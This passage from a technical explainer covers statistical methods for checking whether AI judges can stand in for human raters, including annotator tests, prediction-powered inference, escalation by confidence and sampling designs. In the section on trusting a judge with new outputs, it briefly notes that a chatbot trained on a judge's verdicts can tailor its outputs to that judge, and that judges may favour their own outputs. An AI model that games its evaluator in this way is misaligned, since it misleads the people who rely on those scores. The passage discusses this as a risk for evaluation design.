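The team leaves out one human and, for each item, checks whether the AI judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining raters, or, for numerical scores, which of the two is closer to them. A tie counts for both. The team then calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin ε. The team repeats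 this for every human, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the humans.

The margin allows for the judge being cheaper, so it rises with the cost of the people: 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore count as beating a person who did better. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than an expert on 12, the expert does better on 18 and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.82 and the expert's is 0.88. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's result is significant (p ≈ 0.006), and it passes if the results against the other experts are similar. With the crowd workers' margin of 0.1, it would fail (p ≈ 0.23). A team that passes a judge this way is accepting a small loss to save money, and it should report the margin.

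Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, 25 of the 56 model-dataset combinations passed. GPT-4o beat nine of the ten crowd workers who judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval. The MT-Bench data had only about two human ratings per item, so the failures on it are weak evidence that the models judged worse than people.

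Results also varied within a single dataset. When the models judged photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed the test on colour but struggled with shape, so the colour results alone would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

The test doesn't help a team that wants to preserve disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge of labels always predicts the majority vote.

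### Replacing one rating per item

The alternative annotator test requires the same raters to judge many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test*, by some of the same researchers, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the AI judge's verdict, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, rises by less than 10% at the usual significance level.

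The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. On a dataset about persuasion, all 11 models failed, and replacing a person with the best one lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18.

One of the image datasets has independent correct labels, so the test could be checked against them. People were correct about 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but a correct answer is much easier to define for naming the object in a small photograph than for judging a chatbot's answer.

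When people hardly agree, the older test becomes hard to pass, because a judge cannot reliably beat a person at matching raters who contradict each other. *AltRA-Test* instead becomes too easy, because its margin grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed it when the human alpha was below 0.1. The researchers therefore advise against using *AltRA-Test* when alpha is below 0.2, which rules out several of their own datasets of preferences between generated images, videos and speech.

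A judge model can also pass the test overall but fail it for one group of people. On the DICES-350 safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, three of the four failed among Latinx raters. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in every group.

### Are AI labels different from human ones?

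These tests treat human agreement as the standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* questions whether a human label should win whenever a person and a model disagree. Three doctoral students, who wrote the paper, and 13 language models applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students compared how much people and models agreed, and on which texts, but did not try to guess which labels came from a model.

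On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between the models and people, leaving out the oldest model, Mistral 7B. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the models and people.

Models also tended to disagree with people on the texts that people disagreed about among themselves. In the first group of tasks, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when they did not. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to unclear texts and rules. When they rewrote the rules for one task, alpha between the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students.

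A mismatch between an AI judge and a human label isn't always the judge's mistake, so a team should read some of the disputed items before deciding which is wrong. The human standard in this study was low, however. The students had no training in the tasks, did not discuss hard cases, and wrote the rules themselves, with help from GPT-5.5, from descriptions in the published papers. A trained team might have agreed more with one another and found more mistakes by the models. The texts were political documents and speeches, not model outputs, so the study could not detect self-preference or a bias toward elaborate answers.

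An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each person gives the more popular of two labels 90% of the time, with the exceptions scattered at random. Two people then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). An AI judge might give the popular label on every item except the 10% that concern medicines, where it always gives the other label. It would also agree with a random person on 82% of items. Average agreement would therefore be the same for this judge as for a human rater, even though nobody should use the judge for medical answers.

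### Trusting a judge on new outputs

If people and the judge make the same mistakes, comparing their verdicts cannot reveal them. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would match 90% of these labels. A judge that is right only 80% of the time would also match 90% if it repeated every human mistake and made as many of its own. For items with a right answer, such as a drug dose or a piece of code, the team has to check the answer directly.

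A pass also applies only to items like those in the test. Results differed widely between datasets, and between colour and shape in the skin lesions, so a pass may not hold for a new task.

Using a judge can change the outputs it evaluates. Resnick and colleagues call the assumption that outputs will stay the same the "fixed environment fallacy." If authors know that a language model reviews their papers, they may start writing for it. Similarly, training a chatbot on a judge's verdicts can lead it to tailor its outputs to that judge.

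Suppose a judge agrees with people on 92% of ordinary answers but on only 10% of answers with invented references, which it rates highly. If 2% of the test answers contain invented references, the judge agrees with people on 90% of the test and looks reliable. If training on its verdicts raises the share of answers with invented references to 30%, the judge will agree with people on only 67% of the new answers. The test was accurate for the old outputs, but a random sample of 100 of them would have contained only about two with invented references.

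A team should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the judge's prompt or the kind of request. Each test should use a random sample of current outputs, with extra items on topics where a mistake would be serious. At HUMAINE's rate of about £2.25 per comparison, three ratings on each of 100 pairs would cost about £675 before fees. Even if the judge fails the test, the team can use the same ratings to correct the judge's average score for its known errors.

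## Combining a small human sample with many AI ratings

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is one way to correct an AI judge's average score with human ratings. The judge rates every output, and people rate a random subset. The team subtracts the human average on that subset from the judge's average on the same subset, then subtracts this difference from the judge's average over all outputs.

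Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. On another 400 outputs, drawn at random from the same source, it passes 81% and human raters pass 73%. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the judge's 80% gives an estimate of 72% for the human pass rate on the 10,000 outputs.

The 400 human ratings alone would have given 73%, so the benefit is mainly precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that can be written as

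p(1 − p)/n + (a + c − (a − c)²)/m,

where the judge alone rates n outputs and passes a share p of them, and people also rate m others. On those, the judge wrongly passes a share a and wrongly fails a share c. If the judge wrongly passes 10% and wrongly fails 2%, the variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.1136/400 = 0.0003, a standard error of about 0.017. The human ratings alone have a standard error of 0.022, and it would take about 657 of them to reach 0.017.

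A less accurate judge can make the estimate worse. If it wrongly passed 16% and wrongly failed 8%, the gap would still be 8 points but the standard error would be 0.024. A tuned version avoids this by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain human average:

λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × human average.

With the best λ, the result is never less precise than the human ratings alone. In the original example, the best λ is about 0.74, and combining the 400 human ratings with the AI ratings gives an estimate as precise as one from about 720 human ratings alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, no other standard estimator is more precise.

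An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator from medical statistics, uses the judge's error rates instead of the gap. In the example, the judge passes 97% of the outputs that people pass and 37% of those that people fail. Correcting its 80% pass rate for these errors gives an estimate of 71.3%, with a standard error of 0.025, which is less precise than using the human ratings alone. Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

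The correction applies only to the model whose outputs people rated. A judge that favours its own outputs will overrate different models by different amounts, so a team comparing five models needs human ratings of outputs from all five.

### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge rates.

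The theorem assumes that the human verdict is pass or fail, that people rate a uniform random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts. "No better" means the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes.

People still have to measure whatever the AI judge's verdicts cannot predict. If the model passes a fraction b of the time, the human verdicts have a variance of b(1 − b). With unlimited AI verdicts, only the variance that remains once the judge's verdict is known matters. If half the original variance remains, the team needs half as many human labels.

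A simplified version of the proof shows that at least half of the variance must remain. Among the outputs that the judge passed, the best guess for each human verdict is the more common verdict, which is wrong with some probability w of at most one half. The variance of the human verdicts in this group is w(1 − w), which is at least w/2. The same reasoning applies to the outputs that the judge failed, so the remaining variance is at least half the overall rate of wrong guesses.

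Guessing "pass" every time is wrong for a share 1 − b of the outputs. Following the judge is wrong at least as often, because the judge agrees with people on at most a share b of the outputs. Guessing "fail" every time or reversing the judge's verdicts doesn't help. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. As a share of b(1 − b), this minimum is 1/(2b), which is never less than a half.

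The argument also shows that the limit is 2b, where b is the model's pass rate. If a model passes 70% of the time and its judge is no more accurate, each human label combined with the judge's ratings is worth at most 1.4 human labels used alone.

In the worked example, the judge agrees with people on 88% of outputs and the model passes only 73%, so the theorem doesn't apply. There is still a limit on the saving: no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human ratings by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here that factor is 1.87, so adding the judge's verdicts to the 400 human ratings can give at most the precision of about 750 human ratings.

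The theorem is also less relevant to pairwise comparisons, where b is a model's win rate, because two close models each win about half the time and most judges agree with people more often than that. The saving still depends on the correlation, however. If a model wins 50% of its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, the saving exceeds a factor of two only if the judge agrees with people on more than 85% of pairs. People often agree with one another on less than 70% of pairs.

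An AI judge can agree with people on most outputs and still not reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose people pass 95% of a model's outputs, and a judge passes a random 95% without looking at them. On average, the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of outputs and has no bias, but its verdicts give no information about which outputs people would pass.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in human labels on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Earlier studies they review found that the correction rarely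 increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit still applies to newer judges if the models they judge have also improved. The saving is even smaller if the judge grades against its own answers and the new model gets right everything the judge does, plus more. In that case, adding the AI ratings makes each human label as informative as at most 1.125 human labels used alone.

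Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. Applying the correction separately by topic could also help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics, but this seems rare. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models on the 57 subjects in MMLU, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two on every subject.

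### Choosing which outputs people review

People don't have to review every output with the same probability, as long as the team knows the probabilities. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design. In the first stage, the AI judge rates all N outputs. In the second, the team selects each output i for human review with a probability π_i that it has chosen. The estimate is

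(1/N) × Σ [ m_i + (δ_i/π_i)(y_i − m_i) ],

where m_i is the human rating predicted from the AI rating, y_i is the actual human rating, and δ_i is 1 if a person reviewed the output and 0 if not. An output with a 1 in 40 chance of review counts 40 times if chosen, because it stands in for 39 others that nobody reviewed.

This estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning it is right on average in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If the probabilities are right, the weighted gaps correct any error in the predictions. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate when the predictions are right on average for every kind of output, because the gaps then average out to zero. The team sets the probabilities itself, so it can be sure they are right.

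The weights are essential if people mainly review difficult outputs. Suppose a panel of AI judges rates 10,000 outputs by majority vote:

| Outputs | Number | Panel passes | People would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | 8,000 | 90% | 84% |
| Judges disagree | 2,000 | 60% | 45% |
| All | 10,000 | 84% | 76.2% |

Showing people only the 2,000 outputs on which the judges disagree biases the estimate, and collecting more human ratings of those outputs would not reduce the bias. If the team uses the human verdicts there and keeps the panel's verdicts elsewhere, it gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 45% = 81%. This is almost 5 points too high, because nobody has checked for errors that the judges made unanimously. If the team instead subtracts the 15-point gap on disputed outputs from the panel's overall average, it gets 69%, about 7 points too low.

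The team can avoid both errors by reviewing some outputs of each kind, for example 400 disputed ones (1 in 5) and 200 undisputed ones (1 in 40). The unweighted average gap in this sample is 12 points, which would give an estimate of 72%. Weighting each disputed output by 5 and each undisputed one by 40 gives an average gap of 7.8 points and the correct estimate of 76.2%. Every output needs some chance of review, because weighting can't correct for outputs that could never be selected.

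Having people rate more of the outputs on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly makes the estimate slightly more precise. Kim calculates that this saves up to 12.9% of the human ratings when the judge explains 80% of the variance in human ratings on one kind of output and 10% on another. If the shares are 60% and 30%, it saves about 2%. A bad allocation can add far more ratings than the best one saves. In one of Kim's examples, the best split needs 94 human ratings, while a split that sends people mostly to outputs the judge already predicts well needs 195.

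Kim's formula also gives the number of human ratings a team should plan for. If it would need n* ratings without a judge, and the AI ratings explain a share ρ² of the variance in human ratings, it needs

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² n*/N).

With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and ρ² = 0.7, the team needs 65 human ratings, and adding more AI ratings cannot reduce that number below 60. But 0.7 is an assumption. Dorner and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. At 0.5, the team would need about 105 human ratings. Kim recommends estimating ρ² in a pilot study and planning with a deliberately low value, because an overestimate leaves the team with too few human ratings.

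A team may not know how likely each output was to receive a human rating, for example because volunteers chose what to rate. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates the weights from the data and predicts the human ratings by having an AI judge imitate different kinds of rater. The result is reliable only if at least one of these, the weights or the predicted ratings, is good. As with votes on an open website, weights cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured.

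### Escalation by confidence

The methods so far estimate an average. A team that wants a trustworthy verdict on each item, for example to build training data, can accept an AI judge's verdict when the judge is confident and pass the other items to a stronger judge or to people.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a guarantee for this approach. A team using it chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The team then uses human-labelled items to find a confidence threshold, starting with a very strict one and relaxing it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement among the accepted verdicts, and it stops before this limit exceeds the 10% disagreement that the target allows. For example, if the judge is confident about 200 labelled items, it may disagree with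 people on at most 14 (7%), because the true rate could be higher than the observed one.

Jung and colleagues found that AI judges' confidence was higher than the rate at which people agreed with them, whether the judges stated their confidence or it was measured by the probability they gave their verdict. They therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement.

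Their system queries Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4, and gives no verdict if none is confident enough. The table shows the share of items that received a verdict when the team set the confidence thresholds with 500 labelled items. TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Target agreement | TL;DR summaries | Arena conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
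| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% |
| 95% | 28.9% | not reported |

In 1,000 random splits of the TL;DR data, the system met the 90% target 90.8% of the time, as guaranteed. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen without the safety margin met it only 47.5% of the time.

Using weak judges first can save money. At a target of 80%, a version that prompts each judge once cost 21.5% as much as asking GPT-4 about every item. But at a target of 85%, the main version, which prompts each judge five times, cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item.

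The items that escalation leaves without a verdict are not typical, so the remaining items don't represent the full set as a random sample would. *Trust or Escalate* reports that human raters agreed less often on the items without a verdict (82%) than on the others (90%). Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving such items out can bias the comparison and put the wrong model ahead, just as non-response can bias a survey.

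Having people judge the uncovered items removes most of this problem, but at the 90% target that means about 5,200 of 10,000 Arena pairs. Up to 10% of the accepted verdicts could still be wrong, and if those errors all favoured one model, they would shift its win rate by almost 5 points. Checking a small random sample of the accepted verdicts, with the right weights, would reveal such a shift.

The guarantee covers only the average accepted verdict, so the judge could still do badly on one topic. The Arena data have only one human vote per item, so agreement with people there means agreement with a single visitor. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled items resemble the new ones. When the team set the thresholds on outputs from one group of models and tested them on outputs from another, the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but coverage at the 90% target fell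 from 48% to 32%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* criticises the method for assuming that disagreement falls as confidence rises, which may not be true in practice, and proposes training a separate model to estimate confidence.

### Metric Match

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses AI ratings to choose a subset of items for human review, but it does so to measure how closely a judge's scores follow human scores, not how good the judged outputs are. A random sample of 20 items may contain unusually easy or hard cases, which makes the judge look better or worse than it is.

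Their method first has several other AI models score every item and calculates the judge's average correlation with them. It then draws 20 random subsets of the required size and picks the one in which this correlation is closest to its value on the full set. People rate only that subset. For example, if the average correlation is 0.70 on the full set, the method would pick a subset where it is 0.71 over one where it is 0.55.

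The team tested five judges on 15 sets of human scores, with budgets of 5 to 50 items. On average, the error in the estimated correlation was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer annotations to reach the same error. These figures are consistent, since the error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size. In the most expensive example, experts paid $500 an hour would rate 25 items instead of 50, which would save about $1,042.

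A team that runs only one study will notice little difference between Metric Match and random selection. Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons when errors were averaged over 40 trials, but in only 53.8% of single trials. With 50 items and Krippendorff's alpha as the measure, it beat random selection in 46.5% of single trials.

The method no longer aims for an unbiased estimate, and it loses the simple margin of error of a random sample. It also assumes that a subset that is typical for AI models is typical for people. If the models share a blind spot, the subset can be representative according to all their ratings and still contain too few of the items on which people would disagree with the judge. Unell and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails on the datasets where their method did worse than random selection.

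### Several human ratings per sampled item

Human disagreement limits how much an AI judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed. A judge may predict the average opinion on an item, but it can't predict whether the next randomly chosen rater will agree with the majority. In the earlier example, where scores had a between-item variance of 0.5 and a within-item variance of 1.5, even a judge that predicted every item's average perfectly would explain only a quarter of the variance in single ratings. Each human rating combined with the judge's scores would then be as informative as 1.33 human ratings alone.

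For estimating an average, one rating per item is still best, but AI ratings make repeats less costly. Suppose the judge explains 80% of the differences between items and rates an unlimited number of them. With 400 human ratings, the standard errors are:

| Human ratings | People alone | People and AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, once each | 0.071 | 0.063 |
| 100 items, four times each | 0.094 | 0.069 |

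Having people rate fewer items four times each raises the standard error by 32% when their ratings are used alone, but by only 9% when they are combined with the AI judge's. The judge's ratings already account for most of the differences between items, so covering fewer items adds less error.

In return, the team learns why the judge and people disagree. In the first example, the judge and the human rater disagreed on 48 of the 400 outputs, or 12%. With one human rating per output, the team cannot tell whether the judge made 48 mistakes or whether people are divided on those outputs. If two people also disagree with each other 12% of the time, the judge disagrees with a person no more often than another person does.

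The team should choose the outputs for extra ratings at random. Rechecking only the 48 disagreements would bias the human pass rate towards the judge's. The judge passed 40 of these outputs and failed 8. If extra raters overturn a quarter of the original human verdicts in each group, ten outputs change from fail to pass and two from pass to fail, which raises the human pass rate from 73% to 75%. Any mistakes in the other 352 verdicts, including passes that the judge and the first rater both gave wrongly, would go uncorrected. Two more ratings on each of 100 outputs chosen at random from the 400 would avoid this bias and require only 200 extra ratings.
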